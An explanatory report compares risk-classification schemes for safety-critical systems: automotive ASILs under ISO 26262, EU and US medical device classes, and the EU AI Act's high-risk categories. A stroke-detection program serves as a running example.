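After the level is assigned, a failure rate serves as a target for random hardware failures. Lohn lists approximate hourly rates of 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, 10⁻⁷ for both C and B, and 10⁻⁶ for A. The figure for A is only a guide, since ISO 26262 sets no numerical target at that level. If a million cars were each driven 300 hours a year, about three would have the dangerous failure each year at exactly the ASIL D rate, and about 30 at the rate for B and C.

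These targets don't apply to software. Instead, as under IEC 61508, engineers follow stricter methods at higher levels. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, count 75 software techniques in the standard, which rates each as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each ASIL. For example, running independent software in parallel to protect against errors has no recommendation at ASIL A or B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D. ASILs B and C have the same hardware failure rate in Lohn's list, so much of the difference between them is in methods like these.

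### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive. ISO 26262 therefore allows decomposition, in which two elements share a safety requirement and each follows a lower level. Lohn gives two permitted splits: ASIL D into B and B, and ASIL C into B and A. If levels A to D are numbered 1 to 4, the two lower levels in each split add up to the original level.

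Suppose ASIL D applies to the requirement that a truck must never brake hard without a reason. One controller could calculate how much braking is needed, and a separate monitor with its own sensor and processor could block any unjustified request. The controller and monitor could then each follow ASIL B. Engineers write this as B(D), so that anyone who later reuses either part can see that it helped meet an ASIL D requirement.

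According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), the elements must be redundant, independent and diverse. They are redundant if either one can meet the requirement alone, and independent if no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable both. They are diverse if their designs differ enough that the same mistake is unlikely to be in both.

Independence matters most when calculating how often both parts fail together. If the controller and the monitor each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour and are fully independent, the probability of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁴. But if 10% of those failures have a cause that disables both, they will fail together at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate alone uses up the whole ASIL D target, and it is a million times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence.

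ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), a working draft for the next edition, therefore covers the analysis of dependent failures along with decomposition. If engineers can't show that the elements are independent, both elements have to meet ASIL D. Discovering a shared component late in development can be very expensive, because the team must either separate the two elements or redo its ASIL B work to meet ASIL D.

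Independence is harder to establish for machine learning. Salay and colleagues suggest using several pedestrian detectors with different models and different training data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This would catch many errors, but if all the training sets contain very few people in wheelchairs, the detectors may all miss the same person, and there would be no warning.

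### Do experts assign the same level?

The definitions of the exposure classes leave room for disagreement. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that engineers can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and that the border between "a few times a year" and "once a month" is unclear. Suppose a commuter joins a motorway on every drive and takes ten seconds of a 30-minute trip to do it. By frequency this is E4, but by duration it is 0.6% of the time, or E2. For an S3 and C3 failure, the choice of measure changes the level from D to B. Engineers have to decide which kind of fault they have, because duration suits a fault that is dangerous only if it occurs during the manoeuvre, while frequency suits a fault that is already present and becomes dangerous when the manoeuvre takes place.

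*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), tested how well experts agree when they rate hazards. The researchers recruited 12 people with experience of car safety assessments, eight of whom had taken part in technical committee discussions on ISO 26262. Over four 25-minute rounds, three groups of four rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, but each group kept its moderator. Before the third round, they gave participants rules for converting speeds, distances and times into severity and controllability classes.

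| Round | Rules provided | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group thought the collision needed no special safety process, while the other two put it at the second-strictest level. The rules did not remove this disagreement. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected every group to rate it E4, but the ratings varied a great deal. Controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them. The groups reported making different assumptions about details the rules left out, such as the type of collision. Oddly, several rows of the rules also listed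 a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h as easier to control than a slower one with the same distance and time to collision.

Even in the one case where all three groups agreed on the level, they disagreed about the underlying ratings. In the last round, all three assigned ASIL A to unintended braking, but two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. ASIL A requires the severity, exposure and controllability ratings to total 7, so the third group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did.

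The workshop was small, its participants had little information about the pod, and controllability is hard to rate for a vehicle with no driver. A real project has more time, more data and a review. The results show that experienced people can apply the same definitions and reach ratings as far apart as QM and C, but not how often this happens in industry. Khastgir and colleagues also note that manufacturers have a financial reason to prefer lower levels, which was not a factor in the workshop.

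The German car industry association offers a partial remedy by publishing a catalogue of driving situations with exposure ratings based on statistics. Engineers are also supposed to choose the higher class when in doubt, as ENSEMBLE did by rating every collision S3. This makes ratings less likely to be too low, but two teams may still have doubts about different things.

Language models don't yet offer an easy solution. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis, compared 18 model configurations with a simple program that estimated severity from the difference in speed and gave most roads the same exposure rating. The best configuration, using GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 on ASILs, against 0.171 for the simple program. The program beat 13 of the 18 configurations on controllability and 12 on severity, but none on exposure. But if experts disagree as much as they did in the workshop,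 some of the model ratings counted as errors may be ones that another team of experts would have accepted.

### When nothing has failed

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. For example, a car might classify a white trailer as bright sky and drive into it, even though its camera and processor work and its program runs as written. This crash would be outside ISO 26262, even though its severity and controllability might both be in the worst class.

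The boundary depends on what the developers specified. If they required the camera to recognise every trailer, its mistake looks like a malfunction, but if they required only 99.9%, a mistake in the remaining 0.1% is within the specification. Salay and colleagues argue that a complete specification may be impossible for a task like recognising pedestrians, because people learn such categories partly from examples and can't fully express them as rules. The set of training images that replaces the specification is always incomplete. They also describe a hazard with no technical error, in which a driver trusts an assistance system too much and stops watching the road. In 2017 they recommended that ISO 26262 broaden its definition of a hazard to include such harm.

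The hardware targets would also be hard to apply to a camera. Lohn gives the example of a system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To make only one error in a million hours, it could misread just one image in 36 billion. Most single misread images are harmless, because the next one arrives a tenth of a second later, so this target is far stricter than a car needs. But to set a more realistic one, a developer has to work out which sequences of errors are dangerous and how often they occur on real roads.

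ISO dealt with this gap in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers incomplete specifications and underperforming sensors or algorithms. For the trailer, developers would look for the conditions that trigger the mistake, such as low sun behind a pale object. They could then add a radar, improve the algorithm or restrict where the system operates, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO (2022) extended the standard's scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring the system once customers are using it.

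ISO 21448 has no A to D levels. Salem and colleagues note that it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, but it does require developers to define what risk is acceptable. EU rules for automated driving systems also place this duty on the manufacturer. Developers must therefore choose a tolerable rate, which ISO 26262 had spared car engineers from doing. Salem and colleagues explain that for driver assistance, the industry could use the human driver as an implicit benchmark, since the driver could overrule the system. No agreed figure replaces that benchmark once the car drives itself.

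ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI inside road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. This one deals with AI components that malfunction, the subject of ISO 26262, and with those that work as built but give inadequate outputs, the subject of ISO 21448. It also covers the data that developers use for training and testing, where the trailer problem may well have started. It supplements the ASIL table.

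ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. Work on the new Part 3 began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from a safety testing company, predicted publication in 2027. According to the Chinese version, UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), the new edition is expected to add guidance on machine learning and training data, and must be consistent with ISO/PAS 8800. The comment period on the second working draft of Part 9 closed in March 2026. National standards bodies still have to vote on later drafts, so publication in 2027 looks optimistic. The scope of the Part 9 draft still excludes nominal performance, as does the draft in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*. Unless ISO changes this text, the new edition also won't cover a camera that mistakes a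 trailer for the sky.

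## Risk classes for medical devices and medical software

Medical device law covers software that runs exactly as programmed but still misses a disease. ISO 26262, by contrast, does not cover a car camera that mistakes a trailer for the sky, because nothing in the camera has malfunctioned. The risk class of medical software depends largely on what its maker sells it to do.

Software that flags suspected strokes is a useful test of the different schemes. It checks each brain scan as soon as it is taken and alerts a specialist if it finds signs of a blocked artery. Brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked, so an early alert can save a patient from disability. If the software misses the blockage, the scan keeps its normal place in the queue.

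### The maker's stated purpose

In EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists medical apps alongside sticking plasters, wheelchairs and pacemakers. A program that outlines arteries in brain scans is not a medical device if a company sells it to anatomy researchers, but the same code becomes one if the company sells it to hospitals for finding strokes. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid medical device law by presenting a product as a wellness aid.

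US law also starts from intended use. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images, so the stroke software is a device in the US too.

Once a product counts as a device, its intended purpose also determines its class. The EU has four:

| Class | Commission's description | Who checks the software before sale |
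|---|---|---|
| I | Low risk | The manufacturer |
| IIa | Low to medium risk | A notified body, which reviews the files of one device per broad category |
| IIb | Medium to high risk | A notified body, which reviews one device per narrower group |
| III | High risk | A notified body, which reviews every device |

The same general safety requirements apply to all four classes, according to *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies. A higher class mainly means more outside checking and more frequent reports to the authorities. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions.

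For a software company, the most important boundary is between class I and class IIa, because the company can certify its own class I product but needs a notified body to certify one in a higher class. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, and in December 2025 the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the Medical Devices Regulation. A shortage of these bodies caused long delays when the Regulation took effect in 2021.

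### Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation

The EU Medical Device Regulation contains 22 classification rules. Rule 11 covers software, with separate provisions for software that supports decisions, software that monitors the body, and all other software.

Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, with two exceptions. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, by the law firm Bristows, reproduces both exceptions.

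Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It is in class IIb instead if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger, such as the heart rhythm of someone in intensive care.

All other medical software is in class I. One example in the official guidance is an app that estimates a user's fertile days to help them conceive.

Other rules can override these results. COCIR explains that software which drives or influences a piece of hardware takes the hardware's class, so a program that steers a surgical robot is in the same class as the robot. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class.

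Under the branch on decisions, the class depends on whether a decision could cause death, but not on how likely that is. Read literally, this puts much software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any serious illness could kill someone. The Johner Institute compares the classes of several products with their classes under the EU's previous law. An app for calculating doses of cancer drugs went from class I to class III, and one for diagnosing sleep apnoea went from I to at least IIa. Software for planning radiotherapy was in IIb and can now be in IIb or III, "depending on the argumentation".

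According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the EU's own evaluation of the Regulation similarly found that people interpreted the classification rules differently and so assigned different classes, particularly to software and borderline products. It also found "unnecessary up-classification" of software, which Osborne Clarke links to tools that have only an indirect role in a clinical decision or little effect on patients.

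On the wording of Rule 11, the stroke software is in class III, because a specialist uses its output to decide whom to examine first, and a delay can cause death or permanent disability. But guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, puts software in class III if it diagnoses an acute stroke from images in order to guide treatment. Software that only helps to sort patients by urgency corresponds to class IIb in the guidance's table. The guidance is not binding, so a notified body could still insist on class III.

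In practice, class III software seems to be very rare. When COCIR published its paper in April 2026, the EU's device database contained only three class III software items, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. They were in that class because of the implants they control, not because of Rule 11. The count is limited evidence, because registration in the main parts of the database became mandatory only in May 2026 and many older products could still rely on transitional rules. Still, it suggests that manufacturers and notified bodies have not been applying Rule 11 literally.

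### The regulators' matrix

The guidance takes its table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators trying to align their rules. The forum's 2014 framework, known as N12, sorts medical software into four categories, from I to IV, with IV the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software's output is used for.

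A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if timely action is important to avoid lasting harm but the patient is not normally in immediate danger. Any milder situation is non-serious.

The software's output may be used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or to inform it. Software that treats or diagnoses provides information that someone will act on immediately or soon. Software that drives clinical management helps with diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency, or identifies early signs of disease. Software that informs clinical management gathers information or sets out options, and does not trigger immediate or near-term action.

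| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that flags a suspected stroke sorts patients by urgency, so it drives clinical management. Because a suspected stroke is a critical situation, the software is in category III. If the maker instead sold the same program to tell doctors whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke, so they could choose the treatment, it would be in category IV. N12 includes that kind of stroke diagnosis as an example of category IV.

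The matrix does not account for how often the software is wrong, so two stroke programs can both be in category III even if one misses 5% of blockages and the other misses 30%. The forum's categories have no legal force, and a regulator has to decide which requirements apply to each.

### US device classes and the predicate route

The United States defines its classes by the controls needed to make a device reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registering the product, labelling it properly and reporting injuries. General controls are not enough for class II devices, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows enough about each type to write special controls for it, such as particular tests or warnings. Class III is for devices that support life, are especially important to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and for which the FDA can't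 be confident that general and special controls are enough. Their makers normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The definition makes the class depend partly on what regulators know. A new type of device starts in class III automatically, even if it is fairly harmless, because no rule yet covers it. Its maker can ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. The FDA can also move a whole type of device to another class as it learns more about it. In 2020 it moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and other images from class III to class II, although a missed cancer was as dangerous as before.

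Most class II devices reach the market by comparison with an older device, which the FDA calls the predicate. The maker must show that both devices have the same intended use. It must also show either that they have the same technological characteristics, or that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the new device under section 510(k) of the device law.

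In February 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, stroke software from Viz.AI that looks for blockages in large brain arteries and notifies a specialist. The company's evidence included a study that compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 past scans. The decision created a new class II category for software of this type. Software in the category can alert clinicians to an urgent scan, but it can't remove other scans from the queue, and normal reading has to continue alongside it. Makers of later products with the same use could name ContaCT as their predicate.

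This is much cheaper than proving each product from scratch, and it makes sense when the predicate is good and the new device is close to it. But small differences can add up. Suppose each new stroke program finds one percentage point fewer blockages than its predicate, a gap too small for a study of 300 scans to detect reliably. After ten generations, the newest program would find ten points fewer than the original, even though every comparison had looked acceptable. Special controls reduce this danger for stroke software by requiring each maker to test its own program's performance too. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) route because similarity to an older device doesn't establish that either device is safe and effective, but the FDA kept the route.

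### IEC 62304 and software that is assumed to fail

IEC 62304 is a standard for developing and maintaining medical software. Its classes determine how much development work a maker must do and document, and have no direct bearing on whether the maker needs a notified body. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, has three:

- Software is in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if safeguards outside the software keep the resulting risk acceptable.
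- Software is in class B if it can contribute to an unacceptable risk, but only of a non-serious injury.
- Software is in class C if that unacceptable risk includes death or serious injury.

Class C also applies by default until the maker assigns a class. In class A, developers write requirements and test the finished software against them. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual units of code, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

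To assign the class, the maker must set the software's probability of failure at 1, however good the program is. Only factors outside the software can lower the risk estimate. Suppose a program flags strokes on scans, one scan in 20 shows a stroke, and a patient whose stroke isn't flagged has a one-in-ten chance of being harmed by the delay. The maker would calculate harm in one scan in 200. If the software misses only one stroke in ten, the true figure is one in 2,000, but the maker can't use it to justify a lower class.

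Nobody can reliably estimate how often a new program will fail, whether it is medical software or software under IEC 61508. A developer who follows the IEC 61508 methods for SIL 3 can claim the failure target for that level, but a manufacturer who does all the work required for class C has no failure target to claim.

The stroke software's class depends on what protects a patient whose stroke it misses. If radiologists read every scan as quickly as they would without the software, that patient is no worse off, and the maker could argue for class A. If the hospital moves flagged scans to the front, unflagged ones wait longer, and the delay could kill or disable someone, which makes the software class C. Class B is hard to justify in either case, because the harm from an untreated stroke is rarely minor. A cautious maker would choose C, since radiologists may become less vigilant about unflagged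 scans.

The four schemes therefore give these results for the same product:

| Scheme | Stroke software that alerts a specialist | Highest tier in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| EU Rule 11 | III on the wording, IIb under the guidance | III |
| IMDRF matrix | III | IV |
| US device classes | II | III |
| IEC 62304 | C, or A if outside safeguards are sufficient | C |

"Class III" in the EU and "category III" in the matrix are different levels. The US result reflects the FDA's view that special controls are enough to manage the risk, not a view that a missed stroke is less harmful than European regulators consider it. The practical difference can still be large, because a maker in EU class III would normally have to run a clinical investigation, while ContaCT's maker could rely partly on scans that hospitals had already taken. COCIR argues that for diagnostic software, past scans can be better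 evidence and raise fewer ethical problems. That is plausible for measuring how many blockages a program finds, but a study of past scans can't show how staff change their behaviour once they have the alerts.

### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of EU device law, including a new Rule 11. In its summary of the changes, it predicts lower classes for some devices, including software. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a talk by Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, who said the aim was to match the class to clinical risk, avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients, and follow the IMDRF matrix.

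The draft begins by putting software in class I if its output "confers a clinical benefit" and helps to diagnose, treat, monitor or predict a disease. It then lists exceptions:

- Class III applies if the output is for a condition in a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible harm.
- Class IIb applies if the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or if it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
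- Class IIa applies if the output is for a non-serious situation, if it drives clinical management in a serious one, or if it informs clinical management in a serious or critical one.

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from this text. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, expects medical software to be "generally" in class I, and calls this a fundamental change. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie also expects the new rule to allow class I, which would free some makers from using a notified body, but warns that the terms "serious" and "critical" leave too much room for interpretation. Borrás, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or higher, because even software for non-serious situations is in class IIa.

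Much of the disagreement arises because the draft mentions driving and informing but omits the matrix's column for software that treats or diagnoses. If the omission is accidental, "in a critical situation" means software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation, and the rule follows the matrix. If readers take the text literally, the phrase covers all output, even output that merely informs. The lower classes for driving and informing would then never take effect, because the strictest applicable provision applies.

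| Situation and use of the output | Current guidance | Draft, read with the matrix | Draft, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, treat or diagnose | III | III | III |
| Critical, drive | IIb | IIb | III |
| Critical, inform | IIa | IIa | III |
| Serious, treat or diagnose | IIb | IIb | IIb |
| Serious, drive | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Serious, inform | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious, treat or diagnose | IIa | IIa | IIa |
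| Non-serious, drive | IIa | I | IIa |
| Non-serious, inform | IIa | I | IIa |

If the draft is read with the matrix, it differs from the current guidance in only two of the nine rows. Those rows could still include many products, such as apps that help people manage seasonal allergies, but they don't support the claim that medical software would generally be in class I. If the draft is read literally, it leaves nothing in class I and raises the class in four rows. A court might reject the literal reading because it makes several of the draft's own provisions pointless. Alkhayat said that it is "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" and invited suggestions for improving the text.

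COCIR agrees that the draft appears to put no software in class I, and objects to its undefined terms. The forum's definition of "inform" mentions both gathering information and offering options, but doesn't make clear whether software must do both. A program that outputs a single conclusion offers no options, so a strict regulator could decide that nearly all software "drives" clinical management. The draft also doesn't specify whether the "risk of causing" death must come from the software's output, from the wider situation or from the disease itself, such as a stroke, which can kill whether or not the software works.

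COCIR argues that these ambiguities matter less today because software that drives and software that informs both usually need a notified body. Under the new rule, whether a product needs one could depend on this distinction. Manufacturers write the intended purpose themselves, so they could describe similar software as "informing" instead of "driving".

COCIR would replace the distinction with one based on whether a health professional provides oversight. Software for critical situations would be in class III without such oversight and class IIa with it. Software for serious situations would be in class IIb without oversight and class IIa with it. Software for non-serious situations would always be in class I. A phone app that checked a patient's photograph for signs of stroke would be in class III if no professional were involved, while the hospital's stroke software would be in class IIa.

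It is easier to check whether a doctor reviews each result than whether a result informs or drives clinical management. But COCIR's definition of oversight also includes a doctor who doesn't confirm each result and only monitors the software's performance over time. That doctor may notice after a month that the software has been missing strokes, which is too late for those patients. Even a doctor who checks every alert may still not see the scans that produced no alert. The maker would also describe the intended oversight, so careful wording could still affect the class. COCIR's members make this kind of software and would benefit from the lower class.

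COCIR would prefer no class III for independent software. It argues that software usually harms people only indirectly, through what a person does or fails to do next, and that hardware that diagnosed a stroke would be in class IIb. The hardware comparison is a fair point about consistency, but the argument from indirect harm is weaker because late treatment can hurt a patient as badly as a failed implant.

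### Progress in Parliament and Council

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the proposal. The Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings from the whole package at €3.3 billion a year, so Rule 11 is a small part of what the two institutions have to negotiate.

The Parliament's public health committee had a draft report by early July 2026, which the German industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. The committee had adopted its position by 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*.

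Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomed that text too. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new dangers for patients. The Act uses device classes to decide which medical AI is high-risk. Some of the TÜV-Verband's members are notified bodies, so they would lose work if more software moved to class I.

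EU health ministers met in September 2026 while the reform was under discussion, and TÜV-Verband used the occasion to argue for its position on the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the current Rule 11 applies until a new one takes effect.

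## What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act takes part of its high-risk category from other laws. If medical device law puts stroke software in class IIa or above, a notified body must assess it, and the AI Act therefore treats it as high-risk. The rest of the category comes from the Act's own list of uses, such as marking exams and sorting job applications.

The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Gasiola and colleagues count only three, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a separate level. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

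Software can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system. Under the Act's definition, such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A controller that only follows fixed rules written by engineers would generally fall outside the Act, even if its failure could do as much damage as an AI system's.

### AI in regulated products

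Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- The AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under that law.

Annex I lists laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. For AI inside a larger product, the hardest question is often whether it is a safety component. That question does not arise for stroke software, which is itself a medical device.

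Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. EU legislators explained that the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk.

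The provider has a lot of control over the purpose test, because it states the purpose itself. It has less control over the failure test, which depends on how the product works. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples of both. A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close has a safety purpose. An AI that times the closing of lift doors may be meant only to make the lift efficient, but it can still qualify under the failure test because it could injure someone if it went wrong. An AI that recommends songs in a toy meets neither test.

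The draft defines failure broadly, to include missed detections, late responses and performance that drifts over time. A car camera that mistakes a white trailer for the sky would therefore have failed, even though ISO 26262 would not cover the crash if everything worked as specified. The European Commission adds that failure must be more than a theoretical possibility, but sets no minimum probability. Psychological trauma can count as harm to health, but purely financial loss, reputational damage and mere inconvenience do not count as endangerment.

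These tests apply regardless of how the part is classified under the product's own law. Machinery law has a separate definition of "safety component", so a part can be a safety component under machinery law but not under the AI Act, or the reverse.

### The gas boiler and the new Article 6(1a) to (1c)

One of the Commission's examples is an AI that adjusts the burner in a household gas appliance, such as a boiler, to get more heat from less gas. The 2026 amendments added three paragraphs to Article 6 that are relevant to cases like this.

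Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The boiler's maker could point out that its AI optimises performance and has no safety purpose.

Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A badly adjusted burner can produce carbon monoxide, which can kill people in the house. The AI is therefore a safety component unless the boiler's design prevents the AI's mistakes from endangering anyone. A separate carbon monoxide sensor that reliably shuts off the gas might be enough, because the maker could then argue that a failure of the AI would only waste fuel or leave the house cold.

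The European Commission reached the same result for the gas appliance in a draft that quotes the old definition, which suggests that the two new paragraphs change less than they appear to. An optimiser whose failure could hurt someone is still a safety component, as it was before the amendments. The Act now explicitly excludes optimisers whose failure is harmless, but these did not meet the old definition either.

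Damage to property may be an exception. The definition of a safety component mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI schedules the heating in an empty house and switches it off during a hard frost, and the pipes burst. The amended text would support a provider who argued that Article 6(1a) excludes the scheduler as an optimiser and that Article 6(1b) doesn't reverse the exclusion. It would also support an authority that replied that preventing frost damage is a safety matter, so the AI was never "solely" for non-safety purposes.

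An AI safety component is not always high-risk. The boiler AI is high-risk because EU law on gas appliances also requires a notified body to examine the appliance before sale. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, however, the maker of a smart thermostat can assess its electrical and other physical safety without a notified body, whether or not the maker uses harmonised standards. The maker may need a notified body for the radio transmitter, but Article 6(1c) disregards outside checks required solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. A thermostat that could leave a frail person in a freezing home might therefore contain an AI safety component that is not high-risk. The result depends on how legislators treated radio equipment years earlier, not on how dangerous the AI is.

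### When the law "requires" an outside check

Manufacturers of certain toys and machinery can avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Such a product arguably isn't "required" to undergo that assessment, since its maker can lawfully sell it without it.

The European Commission considers compulsory use of harmonised standards equivalent to third-party assessment, which is a condition for classifying such products' AI systems as high-risk. In its view, a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure therefore does not change the risk class. An AI system that supervises a toy's safety could be high-risk even if no notified body examines the toy.

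This reading fits the wording of Article 6(1) slightly awkwardly, but other laws support it. The EU's new toy safety law states that the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. The 2026 amendments also keep that choice open for products with high-risk AI, which would make little sense if having the choice meant the AI was not high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns businesses that the Commission's approach covers more AI in regulated products than they may have assumed.

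### The eight areas in Annex III

Article 6(2) makes an AI system high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions, where the Act doesn't ban it |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Scoring exams |
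| Employment | Sorting job applications |
| Essential private and public services | Assessing whether someone should get a loan |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges interpret the law |

Annex III lists specific uses within eight areas, so a system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of them. A chatbot that tells employees how much holiday they have left concerns employment, but Annex III doesn't list that use. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses within the eight areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed.

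Under Article 6(1), a product's AI can be high-risk only if the product requires assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) instead classifies systems as high-risk because of their use. Providers assess their own compliance in seven of the eight areas it covers, and only some systems in the eighth, biometrics, need a notified body. A company can therefore sell high-risk recruitment software that no outside body has examined.

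A system can also be high-risk by both routes. Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare, which could cover software that moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue. If both routes apply, the provider follows the assessment procedure in device law. If the reform of Rule 11 moved the software to class I, it could still be high-risk through Annex III, depending on whether sorting scans by urgency counts as triaging patients.

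Classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the intended purpose, although the European Commission proposes limits on what a disclaimer can achieve. Customers can also change the classification. If a company takes a general-purpose chatbot that has not been classified as high-risk and changes its intended purpose to ranking job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties for the resulting high-risk system.

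### The Article 6(3) exceptions

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To rely on this exception, which the Commission calls a "filter", the provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. For recruitment software, they might work like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying details from CVs into a table.
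- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as correcting the grammar in an interviewer's notes.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. An example is alerting a manager that one recruiter has become unusually harsh.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

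These conditions concern the role the AI plays in the decision, not how often it is wrong. A program that ranks applicants almost perfectly meets none of them, while a translation program might meet the last one even if it garbles one CV in ten and some applicants miss an interview as a result. The classes in IEC 62304 also do not depend on how reliable the medical software is.

Law firms expect the exception to be narrow. Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of Annex III. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component gets no exemption if it is part of a larger system that materially influences a decision. Freshfields explains that this also applies to AI agents that work together. If one agent extracts data from CVs, another scores the applicants and a third writes to them, the provider can't normally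 classify each agent separately. A part can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

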